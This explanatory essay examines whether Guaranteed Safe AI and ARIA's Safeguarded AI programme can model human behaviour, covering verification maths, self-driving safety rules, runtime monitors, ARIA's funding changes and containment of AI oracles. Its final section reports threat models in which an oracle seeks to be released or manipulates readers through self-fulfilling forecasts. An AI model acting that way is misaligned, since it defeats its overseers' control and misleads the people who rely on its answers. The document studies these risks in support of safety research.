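When the modeller supplies the set in advance, the calculation is often much easier. A standard model for verification is the Markov decision process, in which a controller chooses an action at each step and the next state is drawn from fixed probabilities. An interval Markov decision process has a range for each probability instead. Specifying these ranges can take little work. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the verification program Storm, a user replaces the probability of a dice roll with an interval that extends 1/36 to either side. Storm can then assume the values in the interval that are best or worst for the controller. A safety proof needs the worst-case setting, which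 the tutorial calls "robust" or "demonic".

The program works backwards from the harmful states. Let $H_k(s)$ be the worst-case probability of reaching harm within $k$ steps of state $s$, which is 1 if $s$ is itself harmful. For every other state,

$$H_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\, H_k(s').$$

The controller picks the action $a$ that minimises the probability, while the adversary picks the worst distribution the intervals $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ permit. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) applies the method to physical systems that move continuously by representing them with a finite number of states. Storm and a similar program, PRISM, can then compute good policies efficiently.

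In the formula, the adversary makes a new choice in each situation. A driver can be bold at one junction and hesitant at the next if that combination does the most damage, although few real drivers behave like this. The bound is still correct, but looser than it needs to be. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses the same simplification for settings in which several agents act at once. The Storm tutorial distinguishes static uncertainty, where an unknown probability stays the same, from dynamic uncertainty, where it can change at every step. Static uncertainty fits people with settled habits and would give tighter bounds, but it would be wrong for people who are still getting used to an AI.

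Human behaviour may also be harder to verify than other parts of the model. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers specifications about the order of events over time, and gives probabilistic guarantees when the probability intervals come from sampled data. It shows that verification becomes more like a game, and needs a special kind of automaton, when an interval runs from zero to a positive number, meaning the event may be impossible or merely rare. People who model human behaviour would often need such intervals, because they seldom know whether any reader will ever take a sentence in a particular way.

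Large models also have to be built from smaller ones, and chance and nondeterminism can be difficult to combine. According to *noDice* (2026), which presents a programming language with both, combining them naively can make the meaning of three consecutive steps depend on how the programmer groups them. The language avoids this by using convex sets of distributions. This matters for ARIA, which wants experts and AI agents to build models in pieces and join them. All this software still depends on intervals or data that describe people correctly.

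### Sound abstraction

The formal condition for trusting such a model is that it is a sound abstraction of the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues define this for systems that involve chance. Without the probabilities, it comes to

$$\alpha(F(x)) \subseteq G(\alpha(x)) \quad \text{for every real state } x.$$

$F(x)$ contains everything that can really happen next, $\alpha$ translates real states into the model's coarser description, and $G$ gives everything the model allows next. Every state that can really happen next, once translated by $\alpha$, must be among those $G$ allows.

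For some facts about people, physics is enough to satisfy this condition. Nobody runs faster than about 12.5 metres per second, so two seconds from now every pedestrian, whatever their state of mind, will be within 25 metres of where they are now. But a car that treats everywhere within 25 metres of each pedestrian as occupied can hardly move through a town. To make the car useful, the modeller has to exclude some physically possible behaviour, such as sprinting into traffic, and this exclusion is a claim about psychology or law.

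Beliefs are harder still to bound, because no physical law limits what somebody may conclude from a sentence. Critics have challenged supporters of GSAI to show what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. A model that permits every reaction is sound, but it permits a fatal reaction to any message, so the verifier approves nothing and the guarantee is vacuous. Averaging over many people can narrow the set of possible behaviours for some purposes, as it does for electricity demand, but not when a specification protects each reader.

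### The distance to the car ahead

The best-developed example of a permitted set for human behaviour comes from driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules under which an automated car should never cause a collision. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted rules that match how people understand the law, let the car drive normally, and are simple enough to verify.

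One of the rules is not to hit the car in front. The automated car follows at speed $v$, and the car ahead moves at speed $v_f$ and may brake at any rate up to $B$. The automated car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may still be accelerating at up to $a$, and after that it brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The smallest safe distance is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

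or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the automated car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho = 1$ s, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ m/s², the automated car travels 21 m before braking and 60.5 m while braking. The car ahead needs 25 m to stop, so $d$ is 56.5 m. British learner drivers are taught to leave a two-second gap, which is 40 m at this speed. The table shows how $d$ changes when the model allows the car ahead to brake harder, and how many cars an hour a lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept that distance.

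| What the car ahead may do | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | about 1,170 |
| Brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | about 1,080 |
| Stop dead | 81.5 m | about 830 |

The last row allows for every possible way of braking, including a crash into a wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car that obeys this rule treats everything in front of it as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. If the model also lets people step out anywhere at any moment, no distance is enough, because even at walking pace the car needs a metre or two to stop and someone could step out half a metre ahead. The guarantee is therefore vacuous, since only a stationary car can meet it.

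The proof is fairly simple, given its assumptions. While the distance is safe, the automated car can make any manoeuvre within its limits. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the car has the response time $\rho$ to react and must then brake at $b$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula makes the safe distance just long enough for this, so the car gets from each safe moment to the next without a collision. The car can also consider each neighbouring car separately and follow the strictest resulting limit, which avoids checking every combination of what the neighbours might do.

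Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved this rule with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their model assigns each car an arbitrary acceleration, then discards values outside the permitted range. The proof therefore covers every driver who stays in that range, whether sensible or erratic, and does not explain why drivers brake.

The choice of $B$ is an assumption about people and their cars. With good tyres on a dry road, some cars can brake at about 10 m/s². If the driver ahead does so while the automated car is following at 56.5 m, and the automated car responds as badly as its own limits permit, it has 5 m less than it needs to stop and hits the other car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because the driver's braking is outside the set of behaviours it assumes.

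Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which determine what a driver may assume about others. They draw on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care towards people one's actions could harm. A driver who guarded against the most extreme behaviour of everyone else could not drive at all, so the law lets drivers make reasonable assumptions. Choosing the permitted set is therefore partly a legal judgement about which assumptions are reasonable, and a regulator might reasonably choose a value that some drivers will exceed.

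The RSS guarantee also covers only collisions that the automated car causes, not every collision it is involved in. On a multi-lane road, a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and it can rule this out only by staying parked. RSS also requires the car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. ARIA's sample specification of harm, by contrast, counts every victim who would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing, whoever was to blame.

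A modeller could try the same approach with advice, and promise only that no reasonable reader will come to harm. This would give a usable permitted set if courts or regulators could define a reasonable reader as precisely as a braking rate. But the promise would not cover children, people in a panic or people who are mentally ill, and these readers may need protection most.

*SanDRA* (2025) puts a gate of this type around a language model that makes driving decisions. A verifier checks each decision against everything that other road users could legally do. The system also predicts what they will most likely do, which helps it to interact with them smoothly, but the safety check covers all the legal possibilities. If a decision fails the check, a fail-safe manoeuvre is always available. This is close to a small-scale gatekeeper, with traffic law supplying much of the model of human behaviour.

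### Drivers who respond to the automated car

A permitted set drawn from past behaviour may no longer cover what people do once the AI is in use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a similar problem for simulators. Suppose a simulator gives the right accident rate for one driving policy, and engineers then change the policy. If the new policy very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may miss the resulting accidents, because nobody had reason to model that reaction. Only a set that includes everything physically possible avoids this problem, because what people do depends partly on the policy the set is used to check.

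*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence from real roads. It uses data recorded by Waymo's automated cars to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of human drivers. The difference remained among cases at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m).

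However, gaps under 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo (9.1%) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). In 91% of the cases involving the Waymo, the other car was going at least as fast as the Waymo when it moved across, so the gap wasn't shrinking at that moment. The data therefore show that people behave differently around the automated car, but don't clearly show that they behave more dangerously.

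Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way. Others may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and reliably, and adjusted their sense of what is safe. For a permitted set, the motive matters less than the change in behaviour. The researchers recommend that planning software add a buffer of at least two metres.

How much these gaps matter for RSS depends heavily on the parameters. If both cars are doing 14 m/s, about the median speed of the drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo, the values used above give a safe distance of 34.8 m, and a typical cut-in leaves less than a quarter of that. But an automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the car ahead needs only about 3.6 m. For the car that needs 34.8 m, the proof's starting condition would fail every time a driver cut in this closely. Under RSS, the driver who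 cut in would be at fault, and the automated car would have to restore the distance. The guarantee about who causes accidents would still hold, even if there were more accidents.

Other studies also suggest that human drivers have no fixed set of habits to model. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, put people in a driving simulator with automated cars that yielded, refused to yield or responded to what the person did. The drivers' responses differed significantly between the three. The studies reviewed in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) mostly found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. One found that people drove more aggressively, but only if they were already aggressive or moderate drivers. Others found that people drove more steadily.

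In the junction example, a change like this could move the share of drivers who push on from 10% to 60%. The modeller could widen the range to include 60%, but the car would then have to be more cautious, and drivers might take more advantage of that. In a game-theoretic analysis that Alhuraish and colleagues cite, Adam Millard-Ball predicts that if automated cars always yield, other road users do best by taking the gap every time.

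### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model with the bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which falls as the number of steps $n$ grows because the chances of getting through each step without an error multiply. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and steps of one hour, the bound is 0.976 after a day (24 steps) but only 0.368 after about six weeks (1,000 steps).

This figure is cautious because it treats every error in the model as if it led to harm. But it requires the limit on $\epsilon$ to hold after any run of correct steps. If the modeller knows only that each step on its own has an error rate of 0.001, the safe bound is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is 0.976 over 24 steps but zero over 1,000.

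For following distances, an engineer could estimate $\epsilon$ by measuring how often drivers brake harder than $B$. The estimate would go out of date if drivers changed their habits. A rise in $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the one-day bound from 0.976 to 0.786.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time, after which it has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but they don't improve the long-run guarantee by themselves, since forty-two consecutive daily guarantees still multiply to about 0.36. They help because, after each period, people can compare the model with what happened and correct it before more harm builds up.

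### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor makes this comparison while the system is running. In Strauss and Mitsch's method, the monitor checks whether the model permits a step from the last measured state to the current one. If it does, the proof also covers the current state. If the car ahead has just braked harder than $B$, the check fails and the monitor signals that the proof no longer applies.

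Something else then has to take control. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has fewer duties and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. It might only have to slow down and stop at the roadside. The main controller can then be as complicated as its designers like, provided it keeps the system in states from which the backup can still reach safety. Ammann's thesis describes plans for systems with a certificate covering the combined behaviour of the controller, monitor and backup.

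The benefit depends on how many errors the monitor catches in time. If it catches a fraction $c$ of them, and the backup then always prevents harm, the bound becomes

$$\big(1-(1-c)\,\epsilon\big)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, catching 99% of errors raises the bound from 0.368 to 0.990, while catching 10% raises it only to 0.406.

A high value of $c$ is plausible for a car, because sensors can register hard braking in a fraction of a second and a stationary car is usually safe. Social harm often takes longer to detect. If a chatbot's advice starts to harm one reader in a thousand instead of one in ten thousand, the monitor can't detect the change from any single conversation. It would need data on thousands of readers, including what they did after closing the chat, and many of them would have acted on the advice before a pattern emerged. A gradual loss of trust in doctors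 or courts could take years to appear in any data, and by then it could have many possible causes.

Leaving behaviour open also weakens monitoring. A monitor of this type raises an alarm only when it detects something the model does not permit. The more reactions the modeller permits, the fewer can trigger an alarm, and if the model permits every reaction, none can. This is harmless if the proof covers all those reactions. But if the model is wrong about their consequences, such as how a wave of hoarding affects the water supply, the hoarding itself will not raise the alarm.

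Even a prompt alarm is of little use if there is no safe state to return to. An AI can stop sending messages, but it can't make people forget one they have read or reverse a run that has already brought down a bank. It can send a correction, but that also affects how people behave, so the backup controller needs a model of their reactions too. A backup controller that sends no messages is not always safe either, because people may need a warning, for example if their water really is contaminated.

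## The view that guarantees should start in narrow technical domains

ARIA avoids most of these difficulties through its choice of problems. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple set out to show "in at least one narrow domain" that an AI behind a gatekeeper could run a complicated system better and more robustly than its present operators do. His examples were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating radio beams in 5G phone networks. Many of the possible failures in these domains involve equipment, stocks and schedules, which an engineer can model without predicting how people will interpret language.

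Dalrymple intended the gatekeeper for businesses where reliability matters, those "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". The four excluded industries all work by influencing what people think or want, so leaving them out removes many of the social channels through which AI could affect people. But he excluded them because they can tolerate unreliable AI, which is a judgement about how mistakes affect the business. An advertiser loses little when a campaign fails, but a campaign that works too well may do greater harm to the people who see it.

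The restriction applied to what ARIA would try to demonstrate first, and his plan still allowed models to include people. Experts in different fields were to link their models, and one of his examples was a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. The mathematical languages he hoped to combine include mean-field games, which describe a large crowd whose members each respond to the crowd's average behaviour.

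### Which social subjects pass the criteria

The thesis lists seven criteria for an early application, four of them practical. The problem should come in many sizes, from trivial to far beyond current methods. People should already handle it, if only approximately or at high cost, so that researchers have a baseline. AI should be absent from it now because people don't trust it, and full control of the problem should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Many social problems would meet these four criteria. For example, finance ministries already forecast unemployment and would pay well for better forecasts.

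The requirement that an application be "known in principle" is harder for social subjects to meet. It means that scientists broadly agree on how the thing works and can measure it in enough detail. Dalrymple wanted the difficulty to be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". The supply chain for a drug probably qualifies, because even if there are thousands of warehouses, each follows rules that somebody knows. Macroeconomics doesn't, because economists still disagree about basic matters such as how much government spending raises output. The effect of a message on its readers doesn't qualify either, because nobody can measure a belief the way a sensor measures voltage.

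An application should also be "predictable in principle", so that small errors about the starting point don't make the forecast badly wrong. This excludes some social events even when the mechanism is simple. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, a hundred people stand in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. The first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The riot spreads until all hundred have joined. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the riot would stop at a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. Bank runs and panic buying can work in the same way.

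Applied to social subjects, the two criteria give roughly these results:

| Subject | Known in principle? | Predictable in principle? | On ARIA's 2024 lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine demand for a drug | Yes, from past orders | Yes, unless patients start hoarding | Yes |
| Patients joining and leaving a clinical trial | Largely | In total, but not one by one | Yes, within trial optimisation |
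| An epidemic | The biology is, people's responses much less so | For some weeks | Yes |
| Inflation and unemployment | Only in part | Poorly | No |
| Crime | Only in part, with unreliable records | Poorly | Only in a warning |
| One reader's response to advice | No | No | No |

Epidemics are a borderline case. An infection that doubles every five days turns one case into about 4,000 in 60 days, while one that doubles every four days produces about 33,000. The difference between four and five days can come from how often people meet, which depends partly on how frightened they are. Dalrymple was especially interested in forecasts under "various intervention scenarios", such as a school closure, and for these the biology is easier to model than people's behaviour.

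He seems to have applied his criteria loosely. The same list includes weather forecasting, a textbook case of sensitivity to initial conditions, and long-term research planning, although there is no agreed theory of which research will succeed. In its August 2024 call for applications, ARIA used stricter wording, asking for domains that fit all seven criteria, but it listed more candidates. These included supply chains for vaccines and drugs, with specifications based on public health rather than profit. Checking such a specification would require information about whether patients take the medicine they receive.

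The remaining criterion is that applicants need data without systematic bias, or a plan to stop the model from absorbing and amplifying any bias. In a footnote, Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways", through its parameters or its overall structure.

Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, but police record 40 in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the first more heavily. A model that treats recorded burglaries as actual burglaries gives the first district twice the crime rate. An AI that relies on this model will send more patrols there, and they will record still more burglaries. The model is wrong because it has no variable for the chance that police record a crime. It can have this flaw even if every line is readable and a proof about the AI's behaviour inside it is valid. The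 footnote is therefore a significant concession, because GSAI relies on human auditors to catch mistakes in the world model.

### Ammann's account of scope

More generally, Ammann says that GSAI suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. On this account, it is a poor approach to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to tractably specify safety. It is also less suitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers lets the modeller ignore individuals.

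That exception is important, and its limits can be calculated. Suppose a million patients take a drug, and each has a 10% chance of ordering more in a given week. Pharmacies should expect 100,000 orders. With $n$ patients who each order with probability $p$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the decisions of any two, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

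If patients decide independently, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is 300, so a stock of 102,000 will almost certainly be enough. If $\rho$ is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 30,000, and even 150,000 may not be enough. News of a shortage could create such a correlation overnight, and so could an AI that sends every patient the same reminder. The law of large numbers therefore makes demand predictable in ordinary weeks, but much less so during the hoarding that a safety engineer would worry about.

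Ammann responds to the objection that this approach is too narrow by arguing that many applications can add up. Each gatekeeper would cover one domain, but the same workflow would produce all of them, so it could reach many domains. ARIA's June 2025 call for a machine-learning team described this as a secure facility where people use contained frontier AI to make narrower applications, each with a guarantee for its own setting. Ammann also expects early benefits from protecting critical infrastructure.

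Domains can share a workflow and its tools, but each still needs its own model and specification, and proofs about separate domains don't automatically combine. Suppose one AI runs a drug's supply chain, and its proof assumes that hospitals order within their usual range. Another AI runs hospital admissions, and its proof assumes that drugs arrive on time. Both proofs are valid, but neither covers what happens when a delivery is late, worried hospital managers order extra, and the larger orders delay the next deliveries. To combine the proofs, someone would have to show that each system keeps the other's assumption true, which here depends on how much managers decide to order.

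Even if the proofs combine, the risks can add up. If each of a hundred systems has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 1%. Critics have also asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work suits the method. Ammann's impression is that more domains qualify than people might expect, but this is not an estimate.

### The first projects

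ARIA started the application projects early so that users' needs could shape the tools. In its August 2024 call, it offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams, which would interview users, gather data, and write or find models and specifications without AI tools. A second phase of about £8 million would support two to four teams in building products. ARIA hoped that an operator would be using one of these products by 2028.

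ARIA funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAGEflex, works on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a central computer to control. The team uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. Power companies have avoided this technique because it lacks safety guarantees.

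PSAL Oxford, the laboratory in charge, lists two main results on its project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) train a separate neural network for each device to act only on local measurements, without communicating with the others. The training includes a model of how power flows through the electricity network, so the controllers can learn to stay within its physical limits. This is useful, but it gives weaker assurance than a proof that no combination of devices will exceed those limits. The other result is a way for AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency by capping their processors' power use. Both methods deal mainly with the electricity, although people also affect the grid, for example by deciding when to charge their cars.

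Another Oxford team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, set out to check AI systems that manage business processes, using probabilistic models and the verification program PRISM. These models would represent employees mainly as probabilities, such as the chance that a clerk approves a claim or sends it back. Yoshida's group also joined a project to design clinical trials with AI. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs trials, announced the project in April.

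The supply-chain project, SAILS, has published more about what it learned from users. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. The start-up HASH leads the project. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, explains in ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that a supply chain that looks like ten steps on a chart may contain 50 steps, 20 branches and several escalation procedures. He says company data are often messy and leave out the decisions that shape how the system works, because much of that knowledge exists only in experts' heads.

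This is a participant's account, but it bears directly on the criterion "known in principle". The people who run a supply chain may know how it works without anyone having written it down. A modeller who collects their unwritten rules, such as when a manager skips a check to get an urgent order out, is already modelling human behaviour. Vilkinsons thinks supply chains make a good test because they have social and economic elements as well as technical ones. So a narrow domain can still include people, although their roles and options are much more limited than those of a chatbot's readers.

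ARIA has not reported a working gatekeeper in any of these domains. SAILS is looking for more industrial partners, and HASH hopes to move from technical foundations to practical use over the next year.

### Why ARIA changed its plans

The largest single award, £18 million, was intended for machine learning. ARIA's June 2025 call offered it to one non-profit organisation that would adapt frontier AI to draft world models, reason about them, find safety guarantees and train controllers. Applicants had to raise at least another £3.6 million elsewhere. ARIA cancelled the award in autumn 2025 without choosing a winner.

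Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. He now thought many of the capabilities the £18 million was meant to fund would soon be developed without it. He also said he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

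ARIA then dropped the second phase of the cyber-physical applications. The pilots were to finish as planned, and a few might be extended. Their larger purpose had been to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than general access through a chatbot. ARIA explains on the programme page that this plan assumed developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong. ARIA also considered the need for guarantees most urgent in cybersecurity.

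Ammann adds in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The £18 million goes to tools for modelling and proof, on top of the £14.2 million that ARIA had planned for software infrastructure and user interfaces. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Cybersecurity comes before energy, transport and supply chains.

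This reverses ARIA's decision in August 2024 to leave software verification out of its call, which it made because AI researchers already considered such verification possible and valuable. ARIA noted in the same call that software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, whose world model is implicit in the logic of the specification. A decade earlier, the American defence research agency DARPA had shown through its HACMS programme that verified software could withstand determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

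Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which would protect internet connections between parts of a power grid or water system. One possible specification is that no message gets through without a valid key. The proof can cover every message attackers could send, so the verifier doesn't need a theory of what they want. Making no assumptions about human behaviour restricts the firewall very little, whereas in traffic it can stop a self-driving car from moving. The model still wouldn't cover an employee who gives the key to a fraudster.

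ARIA's first cybersecurity call, which ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026, offered £2.5–3.5 million to each team that would build verified software and £2–3 million to a team that would attack it. ARIA has since archived that call and says it will announce the winners "in the coming months". It has also opened a rolling call for more builders, who would work in eight-week cycles, and reviews applications every quarter.

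ARIA has not cited the difficulty of modelling people as a reason for any of these changes. Rapid AI progress and the need for better security explain them well enough. The move from supply chains and clinical trials to software, where modelling people matters least, might suggest that the difficulty played a part, but the pilots had already kept to fairly well-understood domains, and the new thesis adds macroeconomics, which was on neither of the 2024 lists.

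The programme now does less to test whether anyone can model people reliably. Vilkinsons writes that the new thesis has stepped back from machine learning for world models, which HASH continues to fund with its own money. None of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists mentions human behaviour or society in its title. A verified firewall would be good evidence that AI can produce large proofs quickly, but poor evidence about a gatekeeper for hospital admissions, where the hard part is modelling patients and staff.

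### Epidemics and economies as scientific models

Ammann's thesis brings social subjects back under scientific modelling, which covers epidemiology and macroeconomics as well as climate and ecology. Here Ammann wants to make complex models easier to audit, combine and use in important decisions, rather than to certify an AI that acts by itself. Because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, the work may involve "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

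The thesis doesn't spell out what consistency would include, but epidemiology offers a simple example. Many epidemic models contain a table of how often people of different ages meet. Suppose a town has 20,000 children and 60,000 adults. If each child meets six adults a day, there are 120,000 such meetings, so each adult must meet two children on average. A model that says three is inconsistent, because it implies 180,000 meetings. In general, if $N_i$ is the size of group $i$ and $C_{ij}$ is the number of people in group $j$ that each member of group $i$ meets, then

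$$N_i\,C_{ij} = N_j\,C_{ji}.$$

Software can check this equation for every pair of groups without knowing how often people really meet, so an inaccurate model can pass. For example, a model in which each child meets three adults and each adult meets one child passes the check even if the true numbers are twice as high. Parents may also keep their children at home when they hear about the outbreak, and a table from before the outbreak would then be wrong, though still consistent.

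Similarly, in a model of an economy, everything one group borrows must be lent by another. Economists can check this mechanically even if they disagree about next year's inflation. Consistency checks could also compare a model with its data, or find conflicting assumptions in two linked models. That would help when a government combines an epidemic model with an economic one to consider a lockdown.

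A consistency proof can't support the safety bound that a gatekeeper needs. Showing that the chance of harm is below one in ten thousand, for example, requires the model's predictions to be right, or at least to overestimate the risk. Ammann's proposal is therefore more modest than the Open Agency Architecture, though it covers some of the same subjects. People would still have to decide how far to trust the model, but they would have better ways to find its mistakes.

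### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A gatekeeper also needs a limit on the probability of harm, which no world model can supply. Ammann wants the people a system affects to help choose the limit. ARIA's October 2024 call offered £3.4 million for research on this and related questions, including how to organise public deliberation about safety specifications and what to do when people's goals or attitudes to risk cannot be reconciled.

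One tool that ARIA wants to adapt is the societal risk curve, which is common in nuclear energy and aviation. It plots $F(N)$, the number of accidents per year that kill at least $N$ people. Society can set a limit of the form

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}.$$

With $C = 0.01$ and $a = 1$, the limit is one fatal accident per century and one accident that kills 100 or more per 10,000 years. With $a = 2$, the limit for the larger accidents falls to one per million years. Such a curve would supply the stricter bound on catastrophes that ARIA's sample specification of harm lacks. The choice of $a$ reflects how much worse people consider one large disaster than many small accidents, and engineers can't work that out for them. But the curve counts only deaths, so it would need a different scale for harms such as a ruined currency.

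When people disagree, ARIA suggests a bargaining solution, meaning a mathematical rule for choosing a compromise. The best-known rule, by John Nash, multiplies what each side gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose a hospital can use an AI in three ways, with gains for patients and staff of 8 and 1, 5 and 3, or 1 and 6. Nash's rule picks the second option, with a product of 15. Adding the gains instead would favour the first, with a total of 9. The people involved therefore also need to agree on a rule and on how to measure their gains.

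ARIA funded six projects in this area. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick studies how to aggregate people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberation about AI specifications. Three others cover AI that follows the law, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety while preserving privacy. The sixth, by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, is titled "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society". ARIA grouped this work on modelling society with law and governance rather than with the tools for building world models.

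People deliberating about a risk still need a social model, because they can't judge the risk without some forecast of what each option would do. For example, parents discussing a rule for closing schools need to know whether other families would keep their children apart or let them meet elsewhere. ARIA set aside another £1 million to evaluate how Safeguarded AI systems affect society, and expected to open that call around late 2026. The funded teams will have to study some of the effects on people that the gatekeepers' models leave out.

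## The view that AI outputs should be kept away from people

ARIA limits the role of people by choosing where an AI works. A more drastic approach is to choose who or what receives its outputs. In the formula for a chatbot's advice, the hardest factor to estimate was the probability that a reader takes a given action after reading a text. If the output goes to a proof checker or a valve and nobody reads it, that factor drops out. The proposal is therefore to keep the AI's outputs away from people instead of modelling how people respond to them.

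GSAI doesn't require keeping AI outputs away from people. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers contain an AI, because a proof about its output holds whether or not the AI is contained. But some GSAI plans depend on containment. Under the Open Agency Architecture, the powerful AI would run on sealed hardware and could only propose policies inside the formal world model, where a verifier would check them. Some readers have described this plan as a set of nested boxes.

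### Question-answering oracles

The idea grew out of research on "oracles", AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of someone who asks what a share will cost in a week. Anyone who knows the answer will take it into account when trading, so the answer affects the price.

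In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst about readers instead of modelling them. They suppose that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle has at least one answer that would lead people to release it, and that it would rather be free than do anything else. They describe two designs meant to be safe under these assumptions.

The "counterfactual oracle" has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. Usually people read its answer, but only after the system has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden from everyone. Software then waits to see what really happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If $F$ is the quantity to forecast, $o$ is the answer, and $I_E$ is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

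$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2, \qquad \text{which is highest on average when } o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E].$$

The best answer is therefore what the oracle expects to happen if nobody ever reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle using a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 by itself, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, the only forecast that would be correct once published, and the company's profit would rise by 75%. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this because it is rewarded only for hidden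 forecasts. In the experiment, its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

Such a forecast describes the same kind of world as the "do nothing" run in ARIA's harm specification. A health ministry could use it to learn how many people will fall ill if no warning goes out. To learn how many will fall ill after a warning, the ministry still needs a model of how people react. The design also works only for questions whose answers software can score later. If someone asks whether a treatment works, doctors must test it on the occasions when the answer is hidden, or the oracle has no incentive to answer correctly.

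The other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can only give answers from a short list, perhaps just "yes" and "no", that its designers believe to be harmless. People always read the answer, so the designers must choose questions carefully. "Which of these shares will do best next week?" is a bad question if naming a company leads people to buy its shares. A question is "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Someone can only tell whether a question about a market or an election has this property if they know roughly how people would react to each answer. The short list reduces how much of society the designers have to model, but they still have to model some of it.

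### Proofs, set-points and unique answers

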